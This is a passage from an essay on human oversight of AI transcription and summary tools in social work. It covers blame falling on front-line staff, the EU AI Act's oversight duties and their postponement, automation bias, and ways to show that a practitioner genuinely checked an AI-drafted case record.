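The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame can then fall on the human nearest to an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human absorbs the blame and so protects the system and those who built it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had seldom practised. They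 made serious mistakes, but airlines and manufacturers had designed a system that gave them little practice at flying by hand and then relied on them to do it.

Social workers may be in a similar position. According to Browne Jacobson, the social workers interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute assume full responsibility for what AI transcription tools write. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) relays the finding that they do so despite a lack of training and guidance. Meanwhile, the council chooses the tool and the template, and decides whether the time saved goes to checking or to another visit.

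It is still reasonable to hold the social worker responsible for the record of her own visit, because often no other professional was in the room. But that is fair only if she can check the record properly. If she has only two minutes to do so, or the supplier has already deleted the transcript, the council should share the blame for an error she didn't catch.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is meant to secure some of those means for uses it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Under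 Article 26, organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how those people stay competent once an AI does the routine work.

Training may not help much either. Gan and Gan cite earlier research in which neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, and Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy.

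The Act's list of high-risk uses includes choosing job applicants, marking students' work, deciding who qualifies for public benefits and services, and some uses in policing, asylum and the courts. Medical AI can also count as high-risk when it is a medical device or part of one. The Act therefore clearly covers a tool that ranks applicants for a hiring committee, and may cover one that advises a tumour board. A tool for Owen's conference is harder to classify because the list doesn't name child protection, though it would cover a tool that assessed whether his mother qualifies for a home carer.

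The Act also exempts some systems in these fields that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. A summary can already contain a reading, as "His father still visits" does, but a supplier could argue that it only prepares for a decision and is therefore exempt.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The Act doesn't govern how a Scottish council uses a transcription tool in Scotland.

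### What a signature shows

A signature on a case record shows who will answer for it, but not whether anyone interpreted the case. A social worker who skims an AI's draft for two minutes and one who checks every line leave the same signature. A list of edits isn't much better evidence, since a careful reader may leave a correct draft unchanged.

A more useful record would contain things that are hard to write without having interpreted the case. These include what she thought before she saw the AI's reading, a fact she relied on that the AI didn't have, and what would change her mind. The social worker's note might read:

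> Before I saw the AI's page, I was bothered by how Owen looked at his mother. The page says his father "still visits". I took that out because I don't know if Owen meant now or before April. I think he is looking after her, mainly because of what the doctor told us about the injections. If he was missing Mondays last winter, I would doubt that.

An inquiry could compare this note with the register and the doctor's account. But an AI could write a similar note in seconds, and if the council made such notes compulsory, busy staff would soon let the AI write them. So someone also has to ask social workers about their cases in person now and then.

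The council could also test professionals' ability to check AI summaries. Gan and Gan propose tests that count how many known errors people find, with and without the automated checker. A council could take closed, anonymised cases, put an error into each AI summary and see who notices. It could also leave out a remark that supports a rival reading, which would test something closer to interpretation. Such a test could show whether the person signing Owen's record would have noticed that "Not when Dad's here" was missing, though no test can give the right answer for Owen.

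Colleagues may need to see the checking too. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated 400 people who could work alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. When seeing others accept unchecked answers made people more likely to do the same, over-reliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51 on the model's scale. Making checks visible reversed the rise. The simulation assumes that people copy each other and doesn't test whether they do, but making checks visible takes little effort. If the social worker's note is on the shared screen during the meeting, the police officer can see that she took out "still visits" and ask her why.
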